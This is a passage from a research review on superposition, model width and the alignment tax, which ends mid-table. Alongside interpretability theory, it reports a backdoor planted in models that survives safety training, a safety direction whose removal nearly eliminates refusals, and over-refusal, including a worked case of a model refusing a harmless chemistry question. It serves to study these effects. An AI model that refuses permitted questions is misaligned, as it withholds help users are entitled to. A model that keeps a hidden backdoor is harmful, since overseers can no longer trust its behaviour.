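In their setting, a network receives features in superposition and has to output a list of *d*′ ANDs, also in superposition. The same architecture must handle any order of the list by changing only its weights. The list has *d*′! possible orders, so the weights must hold about *d*′ log *d*′ bits. A fixed number of layers with *m* × *m* weights, each stored at a fixed precision, holds about *m*² bits. The network can therefore compute at most about *m*²/log *m* ANDs.

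Ignoring constant factors, the limit is roughly 380,000 at a width of 2,048. Doubling the width raises it almost fourfold. The number of features a layer can merely store grows exponentially with width, so doubling the width squares that number.

The theorem limits an architecture that must be capable of every order, and a single function may need far fewer weights. Still, the theorem explains how a model can run short of parameters while its hidden state has spare capacity, which fits Dag and colleagues' results for multilingual models.

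A network may also fail to use the width it has. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) in which 50 neurons had to compute a simple function of each of 100 sparse features. When training minimised the squared error, the network computed the function for only half of the features. When training minimised a higher power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread its errors evenly over all 100. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features, but the outputs were about a fifth too weak.

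The number of neurons was the same in both cases, so a network that drops a feature isn't necessarily too narrow to represent it. With another loss function, the network might have kept the feature in a less accurate form. If two features support different values, training to minimise average error could make the network lose one value completely, where a different objective would preserve both imperfectly.

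### Width and loss

If typical overlaps shrink as 1/√*m*, squared interference should shrink as 1/*m*. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) investigates whether a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, also shrinks as 1/*m*.

They began with a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features were more common than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally pulls weights towards zero. With strong weight decay, the networks stored only the most common features, and the loss depended on how common the dropped ones were. When the setting pushed the weights to grow, the networks stored every feature with some overlap, and the loss fell as 1/*m* for a wide range of feature frequencies. At the same width, networks with more superposition had a lower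 loss.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the loss into a part that shrinks with width and a part that does not, which includes the inherent unpredictability of text. The width-dependent part fell as 1/*m* raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of one. At that rate, doubling the width removes about 47% of the width-dependent loss, and a model of width 2,048 has about 3.5 times as much of this loss as one of width 8,192.

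The match doesn't establish that interference causes the loss. Liu and colleagues measured overlaps only in the output layer, where they treated each token as a feature, not between features inside the network. The wider models were also deeper and had more parameters. Liu and colleagues suggest that depth may contribute a similar share of the loss, so the exponent doesn't isolate the effect of width. They also cite another toy model that predicts a 1/*m* law because a wider network averages over more noisy copies of the same computation, though they consider it relevant mainly to networks with excess capacity. Changing the overlap in a language model at fixed width would be a stronger test.

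A lower average loss is also weak evidence about value tradeoffs. The loss is averaged over all kinds of text, and the features that matter for honesty or harmlessness may account for only a tiny part of it.

### The softmax bottleneck

A language model's output layer has to represent more tokens than it has dimensions. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Guha gives typical vocabularies of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and hidden states of 768 to 8,192 dimensions.

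The logarithms of these probabilities can be arranged in a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. The table's rank is the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows. With a hidden state of width *m*, the rank is at most *m* + 1, because the hidden state provides *m* patterns and scaling the probabilities to sum to 1 adds another. If the true probabilities require a higher rank, no setting of the weights can match them in every context, a limit called the softmax bottleneck.

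A model with two dimensions and four tokens shows the effect. The vector for "yes" points up, "no" down, "left" to the left and "right" to the right. The model can make any of the four the most likely token by pointing its hidden state in that direction. But suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and never "left" or "right". To give "yes" and "no" equal scores, the hidden state must have no vertical component, which makes both scores zero. "Left" and "right" have opposite scores, so their combined probability is at least as high as that of "yes" and "no". "Yes" and "no" can therefore never have more than half of the total probability between them.

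Rearranging the four directions only moves the problem to other tokens. Adding a third dimension solves it, because "yes" and "no" can share a component along that dimension that "left" and "right" lack.

In this example, the bottleneck distorts the probabilities even though the model can still rank any single token first. Such a limit could affect calibration. How much it harms a real model depends on how well patterns of rank *m* + 1 can approximate the probabilities in real text. We cannot determine this from the algebra or from Liu and colleagues' exponent, which combines the bottleneck with every other effect of size.

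### How much room do real models have?

Guha estimated how many directions could fit into the hidden states of dozens of open models without any two overlapping by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance was two standard deviations above the average overlap between all pairs of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Guha then calculated the number of directions using a formula fitted to artificial sets of well-separated vectors.

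The estimate for Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.0645, was about 40 million directions. Nearly all usable estimates fell between about 10⁵ and 10¹¹ directions. The estimates for TinyLlama 1.1B and Phi-2, two of the smallest models, were below 500,000 each.

These numbers are upper bounds on how many features could fit, not counts of the features in use. They are also very sensitive to the tolerance. At a width of 8,192, raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. Llama 3.1 70B is twice as wide as Llama 2 7B, but its estimate is only 44 million because its embeddings overlap less. A model can therefore get a higher estimate by separating its tokens less well, so the measure is a poor guide to how full a model is.

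There is no usable estimate for most of the small models, including Gemma 3 270M and 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and the versions of Qwen 2.5 with up to 3 billion parameters. Their token embeddings overlap so much that the formula gives meaningless results. Nearly all the models with this problem use the same matrix to represent incoming tokens and to score outgoing ones, which may explain the overlap. The features inside their layers could be arranged quite differently.

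Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure how many features a layer uses. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a long list. They calculated each direction's share of the total activity, then took the exponential of the entropy of these shares as the number of effective features. Four directions with equal shares give four effective features, but if one has 97% and the others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2. More than one effective feature per dimension indicates superposition.

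In toy models where the true amount of superposition is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. In Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, an early layer had 5,600 effective features according to the paper's text and 10,000 according to a figure, or roughly 11 to 20 per dimension. Even a very small language model therefore seems to use superposition heavily. But the absolute number depends on the autoencoder. When the penalty on activity was weak, the count kept growing as the autoencoder was given more directions. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

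Comparisons that keep the autoencoder settings fixed are more informative. Bereska and colleagues narrowed the hidden states of small networks that reverse or sort short sequences. The networks needed about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. As the width shrank, the number of features per dimension rose towards one and stopped there. Further narrowing reduced the number of features in proportion to the number of dimensions, and performance eventually collapsed. They attribute this to a lack of sparsity, since these tasks probably need the same features on almost every input. This agrees with the theory that features in constant use cannot share dimensions without substantial interference.

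In another experiment, Bereska and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist inputs altered to mislead them. On handwritten digits, this training reduced the number of effective features in networks with 8 to 32 units and increased it in networks with 128 to 512. Harder tasks also reduced the number. We would expect this pattern if the narrow networks were full and the wide ones had room. We would learn more about how full language models are by running the same test on several widths than from any single count.

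### Interference in a trained language model

The most direct evidence of interference comes from a model far smaller than any in practical use. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and a width of 256. They then calculated its virtual weights, the about 331 million direct connections between its tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. These connections all pass through the 256-dimensional hidden state, so training cannot adjust each one separately.

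Some virtual weights are mistakes. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. If each virtual weight were trained separately, there would be no reason for this one to be so strong, so the Anthropic researchers attribute it to interference from connections that share the hidden state.

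The damage is small, however, because other parts of the model usually override "utions". More generally, the virtual weights with the greatest effect on the output were overwhelmingly helpful, and the strongest helpful ones had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

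In a random sample, about 48% of the virtual weights improved predictions on average, although many of the effects were too small to measure reliably. The Anthropic researchers conclude that the helpful weights outnumber the model's parameters, even by a strict standard. When they kept only 1% of the virtual weights, about as many as the model has parameters, the model performed much worse. A narrow hidden state can therefore support many more useful connections than the model has parameters.

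The experiment does not show that the model was full. The model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so further training at the same width might have removed some of the harmful connections.

### Do clean neurons mean less overlap?

Much of the early evidence for superposition came from individual neurons, which in a language model are the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that the network had too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so unrelated features had to share.

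*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes this explanation. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. By the existence test, size did not cause the mixing, because a network of the same size can avoid it. Cammarata presents the broader argument as a working hypothesis.

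*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and predict when they become active.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

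These findings weaken the case that mixed neurons indicate a shortage of capacity, but they don't settle whether feature directions overlap, because neurons and directions belong to different spaces. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state. A feed-forward block usually has more neurons than the hidden state has dimensions. In Anthropic's tiny model, 1,024 neurons write to 256 dimensions. Even if every neuron had only one function, the Welch bound means that some of their vectors would overlap by at least 0.054. Deeper models have many such blocks, all adding to the same hidden state.

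A neuron can also respond to several features that do not overlap. For example, two features can have directions at right angles to each other, with each direction at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, but a linear readout can still recover each feature perfectly. Shi and colleagues also describe mixed neurons that arise from random starting weights in networks wide enough for every feature.

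Clean neurons could still make overlap less harmful if only a few of them were active at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, reports a test of how many neurons models need on each token. The test covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It kept only the most active neurons on each token and measured how many each model needed to stay within 2.9% of its original loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5%. The share also fell with size in three other model families.

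Each token requires a larger share of the neurons in small models, but that is not enough to show that their hidden states are fuller. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many active neurons as the smallest, but by Guha's figures its hidden state is only about eight times as wide. Counted over all layers, the large model therefore has more active neurons per dimension.

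## When would overlapping features put two values in conflict?

Overlap between two features makes each harder to read, but whether it forces a model to give up one value for another depends on the angle between the directions that represent those values. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) builds a theory of the alignment tax on this angle and derives how the tax should change with width, but the paper contains no experiments.

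### Directions, budget and tax rate

Young considers the hidden state at a single layer of width *d* (in the last section, *d* was the number of features). Safety has a direction *v*, a vector of length one. The usual example is a refusal direction, and moving the hidden state along it makes the model more likely to refuse. Each capability, such as arithmetic or translation, also has a direction *c* of length one, in which a small movement improves the capability fastest. All combinations of these capability directions make up the capability subspace.

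Safety training shifts the hidden state by a vector δ. The perturbation budget *B* is the greatest length that δ may have. It stands for a common penalty in post-training that keeps a model's outputs close to those of the original. For small shifts, the changes in safety and capability are the components of δ along the two directions:

Δ*S* = *v* · δ and Δ*C* = *c* · δ, with |δ| ≤ *B*

The tax rate τ is the squared length of the projection of *v* onto the capability subspace. Suppose *v* has a component of 0.6 along a capability direction and 0.8 at right angles to it, so that τ is 0.36. A developer who wants to leave the capability exactly as it was can use only the second component, and the best possible safety gain is 0.8*B*. In general:

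largest safety gain with capabilities unchanged = *B*√(1 − τ)

With several capabilities, τ is the sum of the squared overlaps only if the capability directions are at right angles to one another. Otherwise, the sum would count a skill twice if two benchmarks measured it.

### The frontier for one capability

Suppose the safety and capability directions are at an angle α. We can split δ into a part along *c*, which has length Δ*C*, and a remainder, which can be at most √(*B*² − Δ*C*²) long. The safety direction has a component of cos α along *c* and sin α at right angles to it. The remainder does most for safety if it points along the second component, which gives Young's frontier:

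Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²)

The table gives several points on it, as multiples of *B*.

| Angle α | τ | Capability change at maximum safety | Best safety gain with capability unchanged | Largest equal gain in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.50 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 180° | 1 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

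At 0°, the equation becomes Δ*S* = Δ*C*, so the safety and capability gains rise together and both can reach *B*. Young mistakenly describes the tradeoff at this angle as "linear and unavoidable". The tradeoff is unavoidable at 180°, where Δ*S* = −Δ*C*. Between these extremes, training for maximum safety raises capability if the angle is below 90° and lowers it if the angle is above 90°.

At 90°, where Young says the tradeoff vanishes, safety can gain the full *B* without any loss of capability. But a developer who wants to improve both still has to divide the budget, and the largest equal gain is 0.71*B* for each.

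The tax rate is the same at 60° and 120° because squaring removes the sign. It measures how much of the safety direction becomes unusable when capabilities must neither improve nor decline. Young allows for a "negative tax", where a capability gain also improves safety, but τ does not distinguish this from a conflict. That could matter in practice, because *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) reports a median cosine of +0.52 between the representations of reasoning and truthfulness inside individual attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. If this were the cosine between two of Young's directions, τ would be 0.27, even though the two qualities would support each other.

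Young also predicts that each capability will degrade in proportion to its squared overlap with safety, but this doesn't follow from the definitions. If training moves the full distance *B* along *v* without accounting for capabilities, each capability changes by *B* times its overlap. An overlap of −0.1 lowers the capability by 0.1*B*, not the 0.01*B* that squaring would give, and an overlap of +0.1 raises it by 0.1*B*.

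### What should change with width

In terms of τ, Young's split of the tax into a fixed part and a part that shrinks with width is:

τ = τ₀ + packing residual

The irreducible part, τ₀, comes from overlaps that would remain at unlimited width because the features are related in the data. Young suggests persuasive writing as an example, since it may use the same understanding of a reader's beliefs as manipulation does. The packing residual comes from unrelated features that overlap only because the model has too few dimensions.

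Random directions typically overlap by 1/√*d*, so if the unrelated directions are random, each adds about 1/*d* to τ. With *m*′ incidentally overlapping capabilities, the expected residual is *m*′/*d*.

For the next table, we assume that τ₀ is zero and that there are 50 such capabilities at width 512. The last two columns show how much safety can be gained without losing any capability, as a share of the budget.

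| Capabilities at width 4,096 | Residual at 512 | Residual at 4,096 | Free gain at 512 | Free gain at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no growth) | 0.098 | 0.012 | 95% | 99.4% |
| 141 (growth with the square root of width) | 0.098 | 0.034 | 95% | 98.3% |
| 400 (growth in proportion to width) | 0.098 | 0.098 | 95% | 95% |

In the last row, the wider model has no advantage. *m*′ counts only the capabilities that a developer wants to hold fixed, so although larger models have more capabilities, how much *m*′ grows is partly the developer's choice.

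The effect is small even at width 512, where 50 incidental overlaps use up 5% of the budget. Halving the free gain at width 2,048 would require τ to reach 0.75, which takes 1,536 unrelated capabilities. The calculation also overstates the effect, because it rules out improvements as well as losses. About half of the random overlaps are positive and need no correction. If the capability directions are at right angles to one another, allowing improvements halves the effective residual and raises the free gain at width 512 to about 97.5%. So if Young's assumptions hold, a severe alignment tax in a small model probably comes from related features rather than crowding.

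Related features also make the decline harder to see. Suppose one capability has a lasting overlap of 0.3 with safety, which contributes 0.09 to τ₀. At width 512, packing typically adds or subtracts about 0.044 from that overlap, so the contribution to τ could be 0.065 in one model and 0.118 in another. At width 4,096, the corresponding range is 0.081 to 0.100. This scatter shrinks only as 1/√*d*, more slowly than the residual.

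A packing residual that reduces capability is a capacity conflict, where the limited capacity is width. Extra width does not remove the irreducible part, but that part is not necessarily an objective conflict. Young's other main example is chemistry, where legitimate work and making dangerous compounds require overlapping knowledge. But a homework question and a request for a weapon are different prompts, so a model with further features to tell them apart can answer one and refuse the other.

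### Two safety goals and one capability

The same geometry applies to two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, when training must leave a capability unchanged. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two goals' directions, and let *a* and *b* be their overlaps with the capability direction. Removing the capability component from each goal leaves two shorter vectors at an angle θ, where

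cos θ = (ρ − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

This expression is the partial correlation, the correlation between two quantities after controlling for a third. Young measures each goal's gain as a share of the most that goal could gain alone with the capability fixed. In those units, the frontier has the same form as before, with θ in place of α, and when both goals gain equally, each can gain at most cos(θ/2).

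Young concludes that preserving a capability makes the two goals easier to combine if their overlaps with it have opposite signs. The next table shows a test of this for two goals at right angles (ρ = 0).

| Overlaps with the capability | θ | Largest equal gain, Young's units | Largest equal gain, as a share of *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 90° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 71° | 0.82 | 0.71 |
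| 0.5 and 0.5 | 109° | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With opposite signs, Young's measure rises from 0.71 to 0.82, but the actual gain stays the same. Each goal alone can now gain only 0.87*B*, so the same gain is a larger share of the maximum. A constraint only removes options, so it cannot improve the best achievable result, but it could help a training method that would otherwise reach a worse one.

The last row shows a loss. Suppose a model becomes both more harmless and more helpful when it reasons better about what the user wants. If training must hold that ability fixed, it can't improve both at once this way.

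### How well do the assumptions hold?

Angles between directions seem to predict some side effects. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) examines three reasons why Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, might withhold an answer: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and potential harm. The ambiguity direction overlapped more with the missing-knowledge direction than with the harm direction. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on questions that the model lacked the knowledge to answer but had little effect on harmful requests, as Young's theory would suggest. The directions for missing knowledge and harm also partly overlapped, most clearly in the middle layers, where interventions worked best.

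However, one direction may not be enough to represent safety. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after safety training. One dominant direction governed refusal, while smaller ones represented features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single safety direction from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models nearly eliminated refusals on standard sets of harmful prompts, but the models still refused about 30 to 50% of the prompts they should decline for reasons other than safety. Young's definitions allow for a safety subspace with several dimensions, but each dimension could then have a different tax rate.

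The assumption that features are packed randomly has less support. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. Words that tend to occur together received similar directions, especially in narrow networks and those trained with weight decay. This overlap could be useful. For example, the presence of "December" helped a network reconstruct "Christmas".

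This result also makes Young's two kinds of overlap harder to distinguish. In a smaller test with 12 correlated features, the overlaps in very narrow networks reflected the correlations. As the width approached 12, each feature got its own direction, even though the data remained just as correlated. An overlap can therefore come from the data and still disappear with enough width, and it may not shrink as 1/*d*.

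Overlap also depends on how common a feature is. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, the features with the strongest representations, usually the common ones, overlapped least. A safety feature that rarely appears in training could overlap with other features more than the random average suggests.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states for mathematics problems and harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The main directions of variation for the two kinds of prompt overlapped more than random subspaces would. In some cases, the mathematics problems overlapped more with a set of harmful prompts than two harmful sets did with each other. These results contradict a purely random arrangement, but they do not measure τ, because the main directions probably include many features common to all text,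 such as grammar.

The theory also describes one layer at a time, but the angles between directions vary with depth. In Qwen3-4B, the ambiguity direction became more similar to the missing-knowledge direction in deeper layers and less similar to the harm direction. The same two goals could therefore have different tax rates at different layers.

Young's equations hold only near the starting model, and two goals that start at right angles may not stay that way during training. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse the reverse of the alignment tax, in which harmless fine-tuning damages safety. They work with directions in weight space instead of the hidden state. Their theorem assumes that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, that the first updates for the new task barely move the weights along them, and that the curvature of the new task's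 loss then steers training towards them. Under these conditions, the damage to safety early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

The two theories also make different assumptions about the original model. Springer and colleagues assume that it is already optimal for every safety skill, so any movement along a sensitive direction does harm. In Young's theory, a small movement can help or harm a capability depending on its sign, which requires a model that still has room to improve. If training has already brought a capability close to its peak, Springer and colleagues' assumption would fit better, and a favourable angle would bring little benefit.

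Finally, Young treats the directions as fixed, but training can change the features. For this reason, the training method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) periodically re-estimates the capability subspace. Retraining could reduce the overlap between two features, so a tax rate measured beforehand may be too high, but it could also increase the overlap.

### Prompts that call for both qualities

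A tax rate averages over prompts, but interference depends on which features are active on a particular one. Leaving aside the final ReLU step, Prieto and colleagues write the reading of feature *i* as

reading = own strength + sum of (overlap with *j* × strength of *j*) + bias

where *j* runs over the other features. However large an overlap is, it adds nothing when the other feature is absent. Overlap should therefore do most harm to two values on prompts that call for both at once, though this is an inference from the equation, not a finding of the paper.

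Suppose a model refuses when its "harmful" feature reads above 0.6, and this feature has an overlap of 0.2 with "chemistry". A question about the boiling point of water activates chemistry at strength 2 and harm not at all. Interference raises the harm reading to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the model answers. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix also activates chemistry at strength 2, but it activates harm at 0.4 because it mentions danger. Interference adds another 0.4, which brings the reading to 0.8, and the model refuses a question it should answer.

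Young's calculation cannot capture this difference because it represents training by one average shift for all prompts, though Young acknowledges that the real shift depends on the prompt. Even if τ is high, a model that moves along the safety direction only when a request looks risky could keep its capabilities intact on all other requests. The damage would then be limited to risky-looking prompts that also need those capabilities.

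Averages can hide such damage. If a model fails on 30% of the prompts that call for both helpfulness and harmlessness and 1% of the others, and the first group makes up 2% of a test, the overall failure rate is only 1.6%. Separate tests of helpfulness on innocent prompts and harmlessness on criminal ones would miss the problem because neither includes prompts that call for both.

Feature combinations that are frequent in training may cause less trouble than rare ones. If two features often occur together, their interference often adds to the loss, so training can reduce the loss more by separating them or arranging them so that the overlap helps. The worst cases should therefore be pairs of features that rarely occur together in training but often do in use.

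### Has anyone measured the decline?

Nobody appears to have published measurements of Young's tax rate across different widths. The closest support for the rate of decline comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that squared overlaps shrink roughly as 1/*d* in language models, but only between the output layer's token vectors. Amin's study covers many model sizes, but it reports correlations between benchmark scores and cosines within attention heads, not the projection of a safety direction onto a capability subspace.

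*SteeringSafety* (2025) compares the side effects of steering in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Steering means adjusting the hidden state along a chosen direction while the model runs. At all three sizes, steering refusal disturbed social behaviours more than other behaviours. Random packing should produce a different pattern in each model, so this consistency fits better with overlaps that come from the data. The tests of social behaviour could also simply be more sensitive. The paper offers superposition as a possible explanation but does not test it causally.

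A direct measurement of overlap would have to be precise. At width 4,096, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which is far smaller than the error in estimates from a few prompts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) compares a safety direction with a direction for politically sensitive topics. With only eight pairs of safety prompts, their cosine in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B appeared to be 0.14 to 0.45. With 120 pairs, the two directions were statistically indistinguishable from orthogonal in four of the five models tested, including Qwen3-8B, and the largest cosine in those four was 0.07. The paper recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs.

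It would also need a baseline, because random directions also overlap less in wider models. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) includes one for a different quantity, how strongly a model's internal predictions lean towards generally common words. Across models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, this overlap shrank with a fitted exponent of −2.01, compared with −0.79 for random directions. For safety, Young's theory predicts that incidental overlaps should match the random baseline at every width, so any lasting excess would be an estimate of τ₀. The estimate would have to keep each overlap's sign to show whether the excess makes the two qualities compete or improve together.

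## Does the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness shrink as models grow?

Since 2021, researchers have compared the effects of alignment training at different model sizes, using test scores instead of angles between directions. In the earliest comparisons, small models lost general ability, while large ones lost little or improved. Those results are the main reason to suspect that small models lack the capacity to have several desired qualities at once.

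### The alignment tax in 2021 and 2022

Askell and colleagues first tested prompting without further training. Before the test questions, they placed a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. Small models usually did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt, while larger models did about equally well either way. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused the small models. Forgetting can't explain the loss, because the weights stayed the same, but it may only mean that small models handle long inputs poorly.

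In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) changed the models' weights. They used crowdworkers' choices between answers to train preference models, also called reward models, and then used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn high scores from these preference models. On test questions without worked examples, this training severely reduced the accuracy of smaller models but raised that of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With worked examples in the prompt, the two large models did about as well as before this training. Bai and colleagues warned that conclusions drawn from small models could be wrong for large ones.

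Canale (2026) notes in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* that Askell and colleagues also found a drop in performance on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and that this drop did not depend on model size. A capacity conflict should shrink as models grow, so this early exception probably had another cause. For example, a prompt full of conversations could lead a model of any size to predict dialogue instead of a story.

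These are all losses of general ability. A model could keep its general ability and still trade helpfulness for harmlessness, so the preference models provide more direct evidence. When Bai and colleagues trained a preference model mainly on one quality, it did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data solved this problem. Larger models were more accurate on both kinds at once and much less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

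A capacity conflict would produce that change in sensitivity, just as adding a second hidden unit to the two-task network made the weighting of the tasks irrelevant. However, larger models also learn more from each example and forget less during later training. Bai and colleagues expect these two effects to partly explain why alignment training harms large models so little.

There is also evidence that training methods matter at a fixed size. Canale recounts that OpenAI's InstructGPT, another early model trained on human preferences, got worse at some language tests. Its developers greatly reduced the loss without adding parameters, by mixing some of the original next-word prediction into the new training. Most of the loss therefore did not come from a capacity conflict.

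### How much training does each size need?

Canale asks how the effort of correcting a model changes with its size. The burden *B* is the amount of training needed to bring an unwanted behaviour below a fixed rate, and the hypothesis is that it follows a power law:

*B* = *a* × *N*^α

Capacity here means the number of parameters, *N*. If α is below one, the burden grows more slowly than the model, which Canale classifies as "scaling helps"; if α is above one, it grows faster. Canale preregistered two studies, publishing the analysis plans before looking at the results.

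The first study reanalysed public data on small text classifiers from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Other researchers had trained these classifiers to detect spam even when an attacker adds text designed to fool them. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with accuracy on ordinary messages within two points of its starting value. The computation needed to reach this target grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters and the 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78.

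All 16 training runs reached the target, including those at the smallest size. A classifier with 7.6 million parameters therefore had the capacity to be both accurate and robust on this task, although it needed more rounds of training. When the training used a weaker kind of attack, no classifier of any size reached the target. On this task, whether a classifier could be both accurate and robust depended more on the training method than on size.

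For the second study, Canale trained seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a rank-16 adapter and the same settings at every size. Each size had three runs, except 72 billion, for which the registered plan had one. A run succeeded if the unwanted behaviour fell below its target and was still below it at the next check, and if accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within two points of its starting value.

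Three of the behaviours were choosing false answers, choosing risky answers to questions about goals such as power and survival, and agreeing with a view the user had stated. The fourth was a backdoor, a hidden response that Canale planted in five models of up to 14 billion parameters and then tried to remove.

| Behaviour | Target rate | α for computation | Effect of doubling size on examples needed | Classification |
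|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 10% | −0.05 | 52% fewer | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated goals | 5% | 0.48 | 30% fewer | Scaling helps |
| Agreement with the user | 55% | 0.89 | 7% fewer | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 10% | 1.01 | About the same | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 10% | No estimate | Unknown | Undetermined |

The fourth column follows from the third. Each example takes computation proportional to *N*, so the exponent for the number of examples is α − 1. For risky goals this is −0.52, and 2^−0.52 is about 0.70.

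Two extra runs at 72 billion parameters changed the exponent for agreement with the user to 0.83, which left it undetermined. When the safety training did not include the backdoor's trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at all five model sizes except 3 billion parameters, so the results show no simple trend with size.

The MMLU condition makes the study relevant to the alignment tax. The 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded in only one of six runs on false answers and risky goals, because it lost general ability while its behaviour improved. Canale repeated these two parts of the study on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the smallest never succeeded. The tax therefore also appears in very small models much newer than those of 2022.

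Much of the benefit of size appeared among the smallest models. For risky goals, the Qwen2.5 exponent rose from 0.48 to 0.71 when Canale left out the models below 3 billion parameters. In Qwen3 it rose from 0.30 to 0.85 without the smallest model, which means the remaining models needed nearly the same number of examples. Canale also proves that if a burden is the sum of several power laws, the steepest one eventually dominates. In that case, a fit to small models underestimates how fast the burden grows among large ones.

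It is unclear whether the smallest models lacked capacity or the training disturbed them too much. At the same rank, the adapter made up almost 2% of the parameters in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but only 0.3% in the largest, and every size used the same learning rate. Gentler settings might have preserved the smallest model's general ability, but the study did not tune the settings for each size.

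The study also cannot show how helpfulness trades off against harmlessness. The models had to choose between two given answers, so they could not refuse, and Canale did not test whether they became too cautious. Correcting one fault sometimes reduced the other too. Training against false answers reduced risky ones by 16 percentage points on average, and training against risky answers reduced false ones by 14.

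### Size and post-training in recent models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) measured excessive caution, among other qualities, in 121 language models. Its 46 tests form nine groups, including safe responses to harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and willingness to answer innocent prompts. Each group has a score from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the average of the nine.

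In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but only to 76.3 at 27 billion. Gemma and Llama models also improved more slowly above about 4 billion. Deniz and colleagues suggest that models below this size may lack the capacity to generalise safety principles. Above it, they consider post-training more important than the number of parameters.

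The overall score is a poor test of that suggestion because it also measures skills such as recalling facts and writing secure code. The separate scores are more informative.

| Model | Answers innocent prompts | Responds safely to harmful requests | Resists jailbreaks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
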